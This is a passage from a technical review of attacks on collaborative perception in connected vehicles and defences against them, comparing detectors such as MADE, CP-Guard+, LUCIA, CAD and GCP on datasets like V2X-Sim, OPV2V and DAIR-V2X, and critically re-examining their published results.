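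The assumption about ranks is the weak part, because it holds only if nobody could tell the new scene from the stored ones by their losses. A car that collected its data on dry motorways and then drives into a crowded junction in the rain breaks it, because honest agents may disagree more there. The guarantee is also an average over all scenes. A detector that flags 1 percent of honest senders on motorways and 20 percent at junctions can still average 5 percent.

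The stored data must also be free of attacks. If 5 percent of the stored losses come from attacks of a certain strength, another attack of the same strength can never get a p-value below 0.05. On V2X-Sim, 5 percent is 140 of the 2,800 stored match losses. An attacker present while the ego agent collects its data could therefore avoid detection later, a possibility Zhao and colleagues don't consider.

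Their V2X-Sim experiment tests the guarantee when the stored and test data differ moderately. The stored data come from eight scenes with two or three agents, and the test uses three other scenes with four agents. The next table gives the share of malicious senders detected, followed by the false positive rate, both in percent.

| | $\epsilon = 0.05$ | $\epsilon = 0.1$ | $\epsilon = 0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
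| Match loss only | 66.7 / 15.0 | 96.3 / 13.8 | 96.5 / 12.4 |
| Reconstruction loss only | 25.5 / 2.5 | 73.3 / 1.8 | 82.5 / 1.5 |
| MADE | 59.3 / 7.6 | 95.8 / 6.9 | 94.7 / 5.5 |

With $\alpha$ at 0.05, the match loss alone should flag at most about 5 percent of honest senders, but it flagged two to three times as many, so the assumption failed even between scenes from the same simulator. MADE's false positive rate of 5.5 to 7.6 percent is close to the target partly by luck, because the reconstruction test happened to flag fewer honest senders than expected, which offset the match test's excess. An honest sender's test doesn't involve the attacker's message, so its outcome shouldn't depend on $\epsilon$, and the differences between the columns are probably due to chance.

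MADE misses 41 percent of attackers at the smallest perturbation. This matters less than it seems, because those attacks also do the least damage.

### Accuracy with MADE in place

The next table gives AP@0.5 on the same scenes, with one malicious agent out of four.

| | No attack | $\epsilon = 0.05$ | $\epsilon = 0.1$ | $\epsilon = 0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 61.82 | 53.30 | 36.36 | 22.40 |
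| ROBOSAC | 59.54 | 54.13 | 52.35 | 53.97 |
| Match loss only | 61.91 | 56.56 | 57.72 | 57.79 |
| Reconstruction loss only | 60.38 | 54.77 | 54.47 | 50.35 |
| MADE | 61.10 | 56.91 | 58.49 | 58.40 |
| Oracle | 61.82 | 59.76 | 59.76 | 59.76 |

At $\epsilon = 0.1$, MADE comes within 1.3 points of the oracle defender. According to the paper's introduction, MADE outperforms the previous best defence "by recovering 22.13%", but that figure is its gain over having no defence, and its lead over ROBOSAC is 6 points.

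In an experiment with three malicious senders, the oracle excludes everyone, so its score of 49.56 is what the ego agent achieves alone on these scenes. MADE therefore keeps almost nine tenths of what the two honest senders contribute to the score.

The match loss provides most of MADE's protection. Used alone, it scores within a point of MADE at every perturbation size, and its score doesn't drop when nobody attacks, despite its many false alarms. The reconstruction test raises few false alarms but loses 1.4 points without an attack. The honest senders it excludes are probably the most useful ones, because a sender that sees a lot the ego agent can't see also causes a large and unusual change in the feature map.

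This drop in score is much larger on DAIR-V2X, the recorded dataset with one car and one roadside unit. Without an attack, the undefended model scored 64.97 and MADE scored 60.58. The match loss alone scored 64.87, so the reconstruction test accounts for nearly the whole drop. The oracle scored 59.43 under attack, which is the car's score on its own, because the roadside unit is the only sender. Collaboration therefore adds 5.5 points on this dataset, and MADE loses almost four fifths of that gain when the roadside unit is honest.

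Under attack, MADE scored between 58.45 and 59.28 on DAIR-V2X. A car that always ignored the roadside unit would have scored slightly higher, though Zhao and colleagues present MADE's small gap to the oracle as a success. The match loss alone scored at most 1.3 points lower than MADE under attack and 4.3 points higher without an attack, so adding the second test would raise the average score only if the roadside unit were malicious most of the time.

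The DAIR-V2X scores that the CP-uniGuard paper gives for comparison are identical to those of Zhao and colleagues at $\epsilon = 1.5$. In those results, 59.43 is the score for the car perceiving on its own, not the score without an attack. CP-uniGuard scored 58.31 under attack, so it probably did a little worse than a car that didn't collaborate at all.

### Colluding senders

Testing senders one at a time could miss several malicious agents whose changes are each too mild to fail the test but do serious damage together. Zhao and colleagues compared independent and colluding attackers in the same groups of four.

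| Malicious senders | No defence | Match loss only | Reconstruction loss only | MADE | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 independent | 21.55 | 55.33 | 50.96 | 55.98 | 57.40 |
| 2 colluding | 20.20 | 53.57 | 41.09 | 53.79 | 57.40 |
| 3 independent | 15.76 | 48.68 | 42.69 | 48.51 | 49.56 |
| 3 colluding | 14.35 | 45.47 | 27.48 | 43.97 | 49.56 |

Collusion barely increased the damage when there was no defence, but it made the attackers harder to detect. The reconstruction test weakened most, losing 10 points with two attackers and 15 with three. With three colluding attackers, MADE did worse than the match loss alone and 5.6 points worse than an ego agent that ignored all other agents.

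A simple model of averaging suggests why the effect isn't larger. If $k$ colluding agents in a group of $N$ all shift the same value by $\delta$, the group average moves by $k\delta/N$. In MADE's test, one attacker shifts the average of two maps by $\delta/2$. The group average therefore moves more than the average in the test only if attackers make up more than half of the group. This calculation is only a rough guide because DiscoNet, the model in this experiment, uses learned weights. It also leaves out the case where each attacker hides a different car.

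The colluding agents here maximised damage but did not specifically try to pass the test. Zhao and colleagues call this an adaptive attack, but attackers who also kept their own match losses low would be harder to detect.

### Testing without stored data

MADE also has a variant for an ego agent with no honest data. It compares the final boxes of every ordered pair of agents in the scene. With four agents there are twelve match losses, three of them centred on the ego agent. An attack designed for the ego agent should affect its boxes much more than those of the other agents, so the three losses should stand out. The variant calculates

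$$S = \frac{L-\text{median}}{1.4826\cdot\text{MAD}}$$

for each of the three, where MAD is the median distance of the twelve losses from their own median, and the constant makes it comparable to a standard deviation. It flags the other agent in the pair if $S$ is above 2.

AP@0.5 was 45.89 with one attacker, 34.90 with two independent attackers and 23.85 with three. When the attackers colluded, it was 35.79 with two and 21.85 with three. All five scores are below the 49.56 that the ego agent reaches alone, so an ego agent without stored data would do better to ignore the other agents than to use this variant. The comparison also requires the other agents' final boxes, which an intermediate-fusion system doesn't normally transmit.

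### Classifying feature maps without decoding them

CP-Guard+, a detector by Hu and colleagues, classifies each sender from the feature maps, without decoding a set of boxes for every sender it tests as MADE does. The ego agent aligns the sender's map with its own, subtracts one from the other, and passes the difference to ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, which labels the sender honest or malicious.

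Subtracting one map from the other removes the background that both agents share. At $\epsilon = 0.25$, a classifier given the difference detected 97.4 percent of malicious senders, compared with 87.0 percent for one given the two maps multiplied together and 62.0 percent for one given them side by side. Hu and colleagues write that honest pairs leave a difference near zero, but that can be true only where both agents see the same things. A pedestrian visible only to the sender also leaves a difference, and the network has to learn that this difference is harmless.

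The network learns from labelled examples of honest and malicious messages, whereas MADE's autoencoder trains only on honest ones. The network's main training loss is cross-entropy, which penalises confident wrong labels. Hu and colleagues add a contrastive loss that keeps examples of the same class together and the two classes apart, hoping that new kinds of attack will also fall outside the honest cluster.

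For each example $m$, the network's second-to-last layer produces a vector $v_m$ of 2,048 numbers. Let $c_b$ and $c_{\text{mal}}$ be the average vectors of the honest and malicious examples, and let $u_m$ be $v_m$ minus the average of its own class. For two examples $m$ and $n$ of the same class, the loss is

$$\ell(m,n) = -\log\frac{e^{\cos(u_m,u_n)/\tau}}{\sum_{o}e^{\cos(u_m,u_o)/\tau}},$$

where the sum covers the examples of the other class and $\tau$ is 0.07. The loss is small when $u_m$ points in the same direction as $u_n$ and away from the other class. The published definition confuses same-class and different-class pairs, and this version follows the accompanying text.

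This loss may not do what Hu and colleagues intend, because subtracting each class's own average also removes the distance between the two averages, which is the separation they want to increase. They report that the extra loss improved detection, but its weight had no consistent effect. Detection was 94.8 percent with a weight of 0.01, 90.4 percent with 0.05, 97.4 percent with 0.1 and 93.7 percent with 0.2. Differences between training runs could explain much of this variation.

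### CP-GuardBench and attacks absent from training

To train the classifier, Hu and colleagues built CP-GuardBench, a dataset of 42,200 labelled feature maps from 9,000 frames of V2X-Sim. Each group has three to six agents, and on average 18 percent of them are malicious. Five attacks produced roughly equal numbers of the malicious maps: PGD, C&W, BIM (PGD without a random starting point), FGSM (a single gradient step) and Gaussian noise. All the data came from one perception model, which averages feature maps. Hu and colleagues split the frames into training, validation and test sets in a ratio of 8 to 1 to 1. They don't mention keeping each scene's frames in the same set, so nearly identical consecutive frames may appear in both training and test data.

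At $\epsilon = 0.25$, CP-Guard+ detected 97.4 percent of malicious senders and wrongly flagged 0.09 percent of honest ones. This false positive rate is far below MADE's, but MADE's was measured under different conditions, with larger groups than those in its stored data.

To test detection of new attacks, Hu and colleagues left one attack out of training and then measured how often the classifier detected it. The table gives detection rates at $\epsilon = 0.1$. At $\epsilon = 0.25$, the published results for each left-out attack repeat those of the ordinary test, so they don't show how well the classifier detects new attacks.

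| Attack in the test | All five in training | This one left out |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 99.0% | 94.5% |
| BIM | 100% | 100% |
| C&W | 99.0% | 85.8% |
| FGSM | 56.8% | 28.6% |
| Gaussian noise | 55.6% | 59.0% |

PGD and BIM are almost the same attack, so leaving out one while training on the other tests very little. Leaving out C&W is more informative, and its detection fell by 13 points. Detection of FGSM fell by half, even though FGSM is a one-step version of two attacks that stayed in training. Failing to detect Gaussian noise is less serious, because such noise did no harm in Tu and colleagues' experiments.

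The results support the claim that the classifier detects untargeted perturbations computed in new ways, but not Hu and colleagues' broader conclusion that it generalises strongly. None of the five attacks is designed to hide or create a particular object, which would change only a small part of the map. The paper's scope also excludes attackers who deliberately evade the detector.

MADE should depend less on the type of attack, because it isn't trained on any. The comparison in the CP-Guard+ paper supports this for untargeted attacks. At $\epsilon = 0.25$, MADE's AP@0.5 was 64.6 under PGD, 65.3 under C&W and 66.1 under BIM.

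### How CP-Guard+ compares with MADE

The same comparison favours CP-Guard+ overall. The next table gives the average over PGD, C&W and BIM on V2X-Sim with one malicious agent.

| | AP@0.5, $\epsilon = 0.25$ | AP@0.7, $\epsilon = 0.25$ | AP@0.5, $\epsilon = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 25.2 | 23.6 | 8.7 |
| ROBOSAC | 62.2 | 42.9 | 63.3 |
| MADE | 65.3 | 45.5 | 65.0 |
| CP-Guard+ | 71.9 | 69.9 | 65.7 |
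| No attacker | 79.9 | 78.4 | 79.9 |

The AP@0.7 results raise doubts about the comparison. At this stricter threshold, scores fall by about 2 points or less for CP-Guard+, the undefended model and the group without an attacker, but by about 20 for MADE and ROBOSAC. A detector of malicious agents only decides which maps to fuse. The same perception model then produces the boxes, so the detector shouldn't affect their precision this much. The two older detectors may have been run with a different perception model or different settings.

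CP-Guard+ also loses 6 points when $\epsilon$ doubles. The size of the perturbation no longer matters once a detector excludes the attacker, so the drop suggests that some attackers went undetected, even though detection rates on CP-GuardBench were near 100 percent. MADE's score hardly changed. Under C&W at $\epsilon = 0.5$, MADE had the higher AP@0.5 with both one and two attackers.

CP-Guard+ ran at a median of 70 frames per second, MADE at 57 and ROBOSAC at 21. Skipping the decoding therefore saves only about 3 milliseconds per frame compared with MADE, and both methods are fast enough for a system that runs at 10 or 20 frames per second.

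### Lowering a sender's weight instead of excluding it

LUCIA, the defence that Wang, Muller and colleagues propose alongside the SOMBRA attack, gives each agent a trust score based on how far its feature map is from the other agents' maps. It uses the score to reduce that agent's weight in attention-based fusion. The method uses no labelled attacks or stored data.

LUCIA first shrinks each map by averaging blocks of cells, which reduces the effect of small alignment errors, and normalises the result. It then adds up the differences between agent $i$'s map $X_i$ and each of the other maps and converts the totals into trust scores:

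$$d_i = \sum_{j\neq i}\lVert X_i-X_j\rVert_1, \qquad T_i = 1-\frac{e^{d_i}}{\sum_k e^{d_k}}.$$

The fusion step multiplies each agent's attention score by $T_i$, multiplies the resulting weight by $T_i$ again, and rescales the weights to add up to 1. Suppose that in a group of five, the four honest agents each have a total difference of 10 and the attacker has 16. The attacker's trust is then 0.01 and everyone else's is above 0.99. If the attacker uses SOMBRA to raise its attention score from 2 to 5, its weight is 0.83 without LUCIA and less than 0.001 with it.

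The calculation takes about a millisecond per frame on a test vehicle's computer, compared with 300 milliseconds or more for ROBOSAC. It also doesn't require retraining the perception model.

The experiments used OPV2V with one attacker. When SOMBRA tried to hide an object that was in the ego agent's own view, the object stayed visible in 94 to 95 percent of cases on three models and 86 percent on the fourth, V2VAM. For objects outside the ego agent's view, the range was 38 to 72 percent.

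The lower figures can occur even when LUCIA finds the attacker. Wang, Muller and colleagues report that the attacker's trust was 0 in every evaluation against ordinary attacks. But if the attacker is the only agent that can see a pedestrian behind a truck, reducing its weight to zero hides the pedestrian just as effectively as the attack would.

The defence worked as well against BIM, which adds and removes objects at random, as it did against SOMBRA when it was used to remove every object. Under both attacks, the models' AP@0.5 was 0.82 to 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.91 to 0.93 without an attack.

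In a harder test, the attacker copied the ego agent's current feature map exactly and added a small perturbation. LUCIA still protected 87 to 90 percent of targeted objects on three models, but only 56 percent on V2VAM. When this attacker tried to remove all objects from V2VAM's output, 52 percent disappeared. In V2VAM, a malicious map can affect the result through the added maximum as well as through the attention weights.

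The copied map matches the ego agent's, so only the perturbation can reveal the attacker. It was probably detectable because it covered the whole map, including the many nearly empty cells where honest maps hardly differ. An attacker that changes only a few cells is much harder to detect. Zhang, Zhang and Mao found that LUCIA and MADE each caught only about 7 to 10 percent of attacks that shift one object slightly.

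### Where comparing senders with each other breaks down

LUCIA's formula cannot identify the attacker when there are only two agents, a limitation that the experiments don't cover. Each agent's total difference is its distance from the other, so the totals are equal and both agents get a trust score of 0.5 whatever they send. This affects every scene in DAIR-V2X. OPV2V also has scenes with two cars, so the claim that the attacker's trust was always 0 doesn't fit the published formula.

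The reductions in trust also always add up to 1, even when everyone is honest. If four agents each have a total difference of 10 and a fifth has 13 because it is looking down a side street, the fifth gets a trust score of 0.17. Wang, Muller and colleagues report no false positives, but they measured this with an attacker present, and the whole reduction went to the attacker's map. They don't report accuracy with LUCIA when nobody attacks.

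The fixed total helps multiple attackers because they share it, so two attackers with equally unusual maps each keep a trust score of about 0.5. In the example above, two attackers in a group of five would have a combined weight of 0.93 without LUCIA and about 0.36 with it. Any two members would have 0.40 under equal weights, so LUCIA reduces the attackers' influence to roughly a normal share.

Attackers are harder to detect when they send similar maps. Suppose honest maps are a distance $d$ apart and malicious maps are a distance $D$ from the honest ones. If two agents in a group of five are malicious and their maps are also $D$ apart, they have the largest total distances when $D$ exceeds $d$. If they send identical maps, this threshold doubles to $2d$. If three of the five maps are malicious and identical, each attacker's total distance is $2D$ and each honest agent's is $d+3D$, so the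 honest agents, including the ego agent, always get the lower trust scores.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GLST*, call this a pseudo-consensus and propose a defence that combines three signals. The first is a distance between whole maps, as in LUCIA, except that the ego agent always gets the smallest distance and so can't become the outlier. The second measures differences only where the ego agent is uncertain but its features are strong. The third measures how closely the sender's pattern in those places matches the ego agent's.

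With one attacker on OPV2V, GLST performed about as well as existing defences. With four attackers, GLST kept an AP@0.3 of 0.69, while the accuracy of defences that rely on a single signal fell sharply. OPV2V scenes have at most seven cars, so four attackers always outnumber the honest senders. The attackers in this experiment worked independently. He and colleagues argue that GLST also helps against coordinated attackers, but they didn't test this.

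Lowering weights has another weakness, which Wang, Liu and colleagues found when they tested LUCIA against HetPoison, a newer attack they designed for mixed fleets. LUCIA reduced the attack's effect on objects that only the other agents could see, but HetPoison still removed 66 to 75 percent of them from the detections. On two of the systems, HEAL and STAMP, LUCIA also raised the number of false detections from 4.2 per frame to about 5.5.

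## Cross-checking maps of free and occupied space

MADE's match loss can't reveal a false car on an empty road, but LiDAR data often contain direct evidence against one, because laser pulses that return from the road surface show that nothing blocked their path. Collaborative Anomaly Detection (CAD), which Zhang, Jin and colleagues proposed alongside their spoofing and removal attacks, uses this evidence. Every vehicle shares a small map of the ground it sees as free or occupied, and the ego agent compares the fused detections with these maps.

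CAD works with early, intermediate and late fusion because it checks only the final bounding boxes. Its alarms mark suspicious places but do not by themselves identify the malicious agent, whereas MADE and LUCIA evaluate the senders.

### Drawing the maps

An occupancy map divides the ground, seen from above, into free, occupied and unknown areas. Each vehicle computes one from its own raw LiDAR points. It discards points away from the road using a stored road map, then fits a plane to the rest to find the points on the ground. It groups the remaining points into clusters, one for each object, then draws the tightest convex outline around each cluster and marks the area inside as occupied.

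To find free ground, the vehicle divides its surroundings into 360 one-degree sectors and splits each sector into segments according to which laser produced the points. A run of neighbouring segments counts as free if all its points lie on the ground. Everything else is unknown, including the ground behind objects and anything more than 50 metres away, where points are too sparse for reliable clustering.

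The vehicle sends these areas as polygons, which require less data than a fine grid. Each map has 300 to 1,000 corner points and is about 10 KB. At ten frames per second, that is 0.1 MB per second, or about 1 percent of the data rate of an uncompressed DiscoNet feature map.

### Aligning and comparing them

LiDAR units on different vehicles don't scan at the same time. If a car 2 metres wide moves forward 1 metre between two scans, its front covers 2 square metres that the older map shows as free. Each vehicle therefore tracks the objects on its map and sends their motion along with their outlines. The ego agent moves each outline to where the object should be at the time of its own latest scan, and removes the area the object now covers from the free space on the map that the outline came from.

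Let $O_i$ and $F_i$ be the occupied and free areas on the map of vehicle $i$, where vehicle 0 is the ego agent. The first check looks for ground that one vehicle sees as occupied and another as free:

$$C = \bigcup_{i,j}\,(O_i \cap F_j).$$

The ego agent raises an alert for conflicts above a certain size, then merges the maps into one occupied area $O$ and one free area $F$:

$$O = O_0 \cup \Big(\bigcup_{i\ge1} O_i \setminus (C\cup F_0)\Big), \qquad F = F_0 \cup \Big(\bigcup_{i\ge1} F_i \setminus (C\cup O_0)\Big).$$

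The ego agent always keeps its own observations. If two other vehicles disagree about a place it cannot see, that place becomes unknown.

The second check compares the merged map with the fused detections. If $B$ is the ground covered by the detected boxes, then

$$A_{\text{spoof}} = B\cap F, \qquad A_{\text{remove}} = O\setminus B.$$

The first area contains boxes on ground that should be empty, and the second contains objects without a box. The ego agent again ignores small areas, because map errors and inaccurate boxes produce them even without an attack.

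### A false car and a hidden car

Suppose a parked truck hides a side street from the ego agent, while an honest car across the junction can see into it. A malicious car makes the ego agent detect a car in the side street that is 4 metres long and 2 metres wide. The honest car's map shows the street as free. The malicious car's map leaves it unknown, so the first check finds no conflict. In the second check, the false box covers 8 square metres of free ground. In a later test of CAD, Zhang, Zhang and Mao give the alarm threshold as about 2.7 square metres in one place and 1.7 in another, and the overlap exceeds both.

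Now suppose the malicious car hides a real car in the side street. The honest car sees the hidden car's rear and one side, so the points form an L, and their convex outline is a triangle of about 4 square metres. No detected box covers this area, so the second check raises an alarm. If the honest car saw only the rear, the outline would be a thin strip, and its area might be too small to raise an alarm.

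Even if the malicious car falsifies its own map, a contradiction remains, because it can't alter the honest car's map. If it marks the false car's position as occupied, the first check detects a conflict between the two maps. If it marks the position as free or unknown, the second check detects a box on free ground. The same applies when it tries to hide a real car, with "free" and "occupied" swapped.

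The attacker still does better by causing a conflict, because the side street then becomes unknown on the merged map and the second check no longer rejects the false box. The ego agent learns only that two vehicles disagree. A majority vote could resolve the conflict if more vehicles observed the street, but Zhang, Jin and colleagues concede that voting is of limited use when honest vehicles don't outnumber malicious ones. The attacker could also mark large areas falsely to make as much of the merged map as possible unknown. The ego agent's own map limits this tactic, because a vehicle that contradicts it exposes itself immediately.

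### When no honest vehicle sees the place

If the truck also hid the side street from the honest car, both honest maps would show it as unknown, and neither check would find anything. CAD therefore needs at least one honest agent that can see the area in question. With a single sender, as in DAIR-V2X, the ego agent can trust only its own map.

In the simulated scenes, the honest maps covered 95.6 percent of the area within 30 metres of the victim and 99.9 percent within 10 metres. Zhang, Jin and colleagues conclude that an attacker has very little chance of going unnoticed at distances that matter for safety. But average coverage is a weak guarantee against an attacker who can choose where to attack. A circle with a radius of 30 metres covers about 2,830 square metres, so the uncovered 4.4 percent is about 124 square metres, the area of 15 cars.

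*Learning Mutual View Information Graph for Adaptive Adversarial Collaborative Perception* (Tao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack that looks for these gaps. A neural network uses occupancy maps from recent frames to predict where the honest vehicles will have poor coverage, and the attacker places the false car there. CAD caught 83.5 percent of ordinary spoofing attacks in these scenarios but only 32.0 percent of the new ones. It caught 15.1 percent with one honest vehicle and 36.2 percent with three. The method helps less with removing a real car, because the attacker can't choose where that car is, and CAD still caught 78.2 percent of removals.

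These results are hard to reconcile with near-complete coverage around the victim, since the attacker could normally choose only from a zone of 20 by 20 metres. The attack tends to pick spots next to obstacles with few LiDAR points, so some false boxes may overlap too little free ground to trigger an alarm. Keeping the false car in place is harder, as CAD's detection rate rose to 63.2 percent when the attack persisted for three frames.

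### What the detection rates count

The abstract of the CAD paper gives a detection rate of 91.5 percent with a false positive rate of 3 percent. The main results instead give the share of attack attempts that led to an alarm at the target and the true positive rate over the whole scene, which also counts false boxes and missed cars that the perception model produces on its own. The next table shows both rates, in percent, along with the whole-scene rate when the ego agent uses only its own map.

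| Attack | Alarm at the target | All errors in the scene | All errors, ego agent's map only | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early fusion, spoofing | 83.8 | 80.9 | 71.7 | 2.0 |
| Early fusion, removal | 81.2 | 38.0 | 24.0 | 5.6 |
| Intermediate fusion, spoofing | 83.4 | 80.1 | 70.4 | 2.0 |
| Intermediate fusion, removal | 83.6 | 42.5 | 28.7 | 2.2 |
| Late fusion, spoofing | 80.8 | 84.8 | 78.1 | 2.7 |

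CAD raised an alarm at the target in more than 80 percent of removal attempts. Its whole-scene rates for removal were only around 40 percent, mainly because of distant cars, beyond the 50-metre range of the maps, that the perception model misses on its own. Similarly, CAD caught the untargeted attack by Tu and colleagues in every frame but flagged only 34 to 40 percent of the errors, because many of them were far away.

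The paper doesn't explain why the headline detection rate is higher than every rate in the table. The rates in the first column include failed attacks, which left nothing to detect. If none of the alarms came from failed attacks, CAD caught 84 to 97 percent of successful attacks on early and intermediate fusion, averaging 92 percent. That average is close to the headline rate and may explain it. The false positive rate for removal attacks on early fusion was 5.6 percent, higher than the headline false positive rate.

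Most of the false positives were alarms about boxes drawn around real cars but with an IoU below 0.5 with the true position. The scoring treats these boxes as normal, but an alarm about a badly misplaced box could still be useful to the driving software.

In a separate check of these results on the same simulated scenarios, Tao and colleagues measured detection rates of 83.5 percent for spoofing and 90.1 percent for removal, with false positive rates of about 1 percent.

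On the Mcity recordings, CAD had a true positive rate of 85.3 percent and a false positive rate of 2.6 percent. Its alarms came an average of 1.5 seconds before the collision or hard braking that the attack would have caused. In the right-turn scenario, the false car was in the victim's blind spot, and the third car's map exposed it when it was 15 metres away.

These eight staged scenarios may be easier than ordinary traffic. Zhang, Zhang and Mao, two of whom had worked on CAD, later tested it on attacks that shift a car by 0.5 to 2 metres. CAD caught 47 to 73 percent of these attacks on simulated data but only 21.5 percent on V2X-Real, where the occupancy maps disagreed with the detections even without an attack.

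### Timing errors, small objects and a second attacker

To test the alignment step, Zhang, Jin and colleagues delayed each LiDAR frame by 100 milliseconds with probability one half. At a false positive rate below 5 percent, CAD flagged 60 percent of spoofing errors and 40 percent of removal errors. Without the motion correction, it flagged 35 and 15 percent. The researchers describe the corrected results as close to those with perfect timing. That is true for removal, but the spoofing rate is about 20 points below the rate in the table.

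Position errors of up to 0.2 metres and 0.2 degrees had a smaller effect, lowering the true positive rate by 3.1 points and raising the false positive rate by 0.2 points.

Small objects are harder because CAD measures a conflict by its area. A pedestrian covers perhaps a quarter of a square metre, so a threshold suitable for cars would miss every false pedestrian, while a much lower one would let small map errors trigger alarms. With thresholds chosen for each object type, CAD flagged 78.4 percent of spoofing errors and 38.2 percent of removal errors for pedestrians, similar to the rates for cars, but with false positive rates of 14.5 and 13.9 percent. For cyclists, it flagged 81.7 percent of spoofing errors and 29.4 percent of removal errors, with about 6 percent false positives. The paper labels these pairs in reverse order, but its text makes the correct order clear.

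A second attacker lowered the true positive rate by 5 points on average, because it left fewer maps from honest agents to cover the scene. Since a single disagreement is enough for a conflict, two attackers can't outvote an honest agent in the checks themselves, but they can when the ego agent tries to decide who is lying.

### Comparison with CARLO, LIFE and MDS

Zhang, Jin and colleagues compared CAD with three earlier detectors. One is CARLO, which an attacker can evade with physically plausible points. CARLO also needs the sender's raw point cloud, so the ego agent can't apply it to a feature map.

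LIFE compares the objects that a camera and a LiDAR unit detect. In the test, the ego agent matched its own camera images against the point clouds it received. LIFE flagged about 80 percent of spoofing and removal errors in early fusion but had a false positive rate of 26 percent, because both the camera model and the LiDAR model make mistakes about distant objects. The ego agent's camera also has blind spots. LIFE also checks for sudden changes between camera frames, but an attacker can avoid this check by attacking continuously.

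MDS, a misbehaviour detection system for vehicles that share bounding boxes, is the most similar method to CAD. Each vehicle compares the final detections with its own occupancy map, and the group votes on whether something is wrong. An attacker can defeat the vote by sending false data only to the victim, because the other vehicles have nothing to report. MDS's true positive rate was 9 to 15 percentage points lower than CAD's, about as much as CAD's rate drops when the ego agent uses only its own map.

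### Whether the extra messages are worth it

Zhao and colleagues did not compare MADE with CAD. They object that CAD makes every agent produce and share information used only for defence, while MADE is limited to the messages that the perception system already exchanges. However, CAD doesn't need the stored honest data that MADE uses.

The maps add only about 1 percent to the traffic of uncompressed feature maps, so bandwidth is a weak reason to object. Computation time is a bigger concern. The whole process takes 92 milliseconds on a test vehicle's computer, including 10 for transmission and 15 for the checks. It runs alongside normal perception and finishes within a 100-millisecond cycle, but it would be too slow for a system running at 20 frames per second. Clustering the LiDAR points takes a relatively large amount of computation. CAD also needs manufacturers to agree on a map format,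 because a car that sends no map can't help detect attacks.

Tao and colleagues attribute CAD's advantage over other detectors to the extra maps, which those detectors don't use. In their test, ROBOSAC, CP-Guard and *GCP* (Tao, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a detector that also looks at earlier frames, caught 12 to 21 percent of the spoofing and removal attacks that CAD mostly detected. But the table above suggests that much of the advantage comes from comparing boxes with raw LiDAR evidence, which the ego agent can do without messages from other agents. For spoofing, the ego agent's own map accounts for about nine tenths of the whole-scene rate, and the shared maps add 7 to 10 percentage points. For removal, the shared maps add about 14 points, a third or more of the total.

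These averages probably understate the value of sharing, because every target was within 30 metres of the victim, whose own LiDAR often had a clear view at that range. In a blind spot, the ego agent's map is empty, so another vehicle's map is the only evidence of what is there.

The shared maps also help attackers find places that no other vehicle can see. CAD caught 32.0 percent of the false cars when the attack by Tao and colleagues used the shared maps, and 52.1 percent when it used estimated maps with an error rate of 30 percent. Tao and colleagues suggest adding noise to the maps or encrypting them. Noise would also make the checks less precise, and encryption would not keep the maps from a malicious member that is entitled to read them.

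## Using earlier frames and a sender's record

When no honest agent can see into a side street, the current frame contains no evidence against a false car there. Earlier frames might contain some, because a real car has to drive into the street first. A car that appears from nowhere and jumps three metres sideways in the next frame is probably false, even if each frame looks normal by itself. Earlier frames also show how reliable a sender has been, which matters when an attacker mixes false messages with honest ones. Most of the detectors described so far check each frame separately and don't use this evidence.

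### Errors in the ego agent's blind area

Tao and colleagues, who proposed the detector GCP, first built an attack to show what single-frame tests miss. An ordinary PGD attack causes errors throughout the scene, even on cars that the ego agent sees clearly, so ROBOSAC and MADE can detect it. Their blind area confusion (BAC) attack concentrates the errors where the ego agent has little data of its own.

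The attacker can estimate this area because the ego agent shares its feature map with the group. The attack has four steps:

1. The attacker decodes the ego agent's map alone, which gives the objects that the ego agent can detect by itself.
2. It fuses that map with its own and decodes the result. Any objects that appear only now are probably in the ego agent's blind area.
3. It labels the grid cells around the first set of objects "confident" and those around the second set "blind", then spreads both labels to neighbouring cells until they cover the map.
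4. It optimises a perturbation, giving errors in the blind area more weight.

The weight of each cell in the last step is

$$W = w\,M + S, \qquad S = 1-\sigma\big(|Y'-Y_{\text{true}}|-\Delta_o\big),$$

where $M$ is 1 in the blind area and 0 elsewhere, $w$ sets how strongly the attack favours that area, and $\sigma$ is an S-shaped function with values between 0 and 1. The term $S$ shrinks as the error in the output grows beyond $\Delta_o$, which discourages conspicuous errors. The effect is mild. With $\Delta_o = 0.5$, $S$ is 0.62 for a confidence score with no error and 0.38 for one that is off by 1, the largest possible error.

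The attack takes about 45 milliseconds per frame. Tao and colleagues assume that this leaves time to use the ego agent's current map. Zhang, Jin and colleagues had rejected that assumption as unrealistic for earlier attacks.

The next table gives results on V2X-Sim with two malicious agents and a quarter of all messages falsified. In a group of five or six agents, that means each attacker falsifies about 63 to 75 percent of its messages. The scores are averages over three timing patterns: false messages sent at random, in bursts, or with increasing frequency.

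| | PGD, AP@0.5 | BAC, AP@0.5 | BAC, AP@0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 36.65 | 54.83 | 45.11 |
| ROBOSAC | 73.31 | 68.11 | 64.77 |
| MADE | 77.07 | 64.00 | 54.48 |
| CP-Guard | 76.54 | 67.22 | 63.88 |
| Voting on finished boxes | 71.18 | 70.38 | 68.02 |
| GCP | 77.54 | 76.64 | 75.64 |
| Ego agent alone | 64.08 | 64.08 | 61.99 |
| No attacker | 80.52 | 80.52 | 78.65 |

BAC does less damage than PGD when there is no defence, but more of its damage remains when detectors are used. With MADE, the ego agent does no better than it would alone, and at the stricter IoU threshold it does 7.5 points worse. The simplest defence in the comparison, which collects finished bounding boxes from all agents and filters them by a vote, beats ROBOSAC, MADE and CP-Guard under BAC.

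### How GCP checks motion

GCP's first test compares the ego agent's own boxes with the boxes after fusion with one sender. It uses the same penalty per box as MADE's match loss, but multiplies it by the ego agent's confidence at the box's location. Suppose a message makes two cars disappear, one that the ego agent detects with confidence 0.9 and a distant one that it detects with confidence 0.2. With $\phi = 1$, MADE's penalties are 1.9 and 1.2. If the confidence at each location equals that of the box, GCP's penalties are 1.71 and 0.24, so the distant car has little effect on the result.

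This weighting lets an honest agent correct the ego agent's view of distant or half-hidden objects without arousing suspicion. It also makes an attacker's errors about those objects harder to detect, so GCP checks them with a second test based on motion.

The motion test covers boxes that the ego agent detects with low confidence or doesn't detect at all. For each one, GCP finds the best match in the previous frame, then the best match for that box in the frame before, and so on for five frames. The corners of the boxes form a path. An LSTM autoencoder, which works like MADE's autoencoder but reads a sequence step by step, has learned how real objects move from the labelled objects in V2X-Sim. Paths that it rebuilds badly are suspicious. The motion score is

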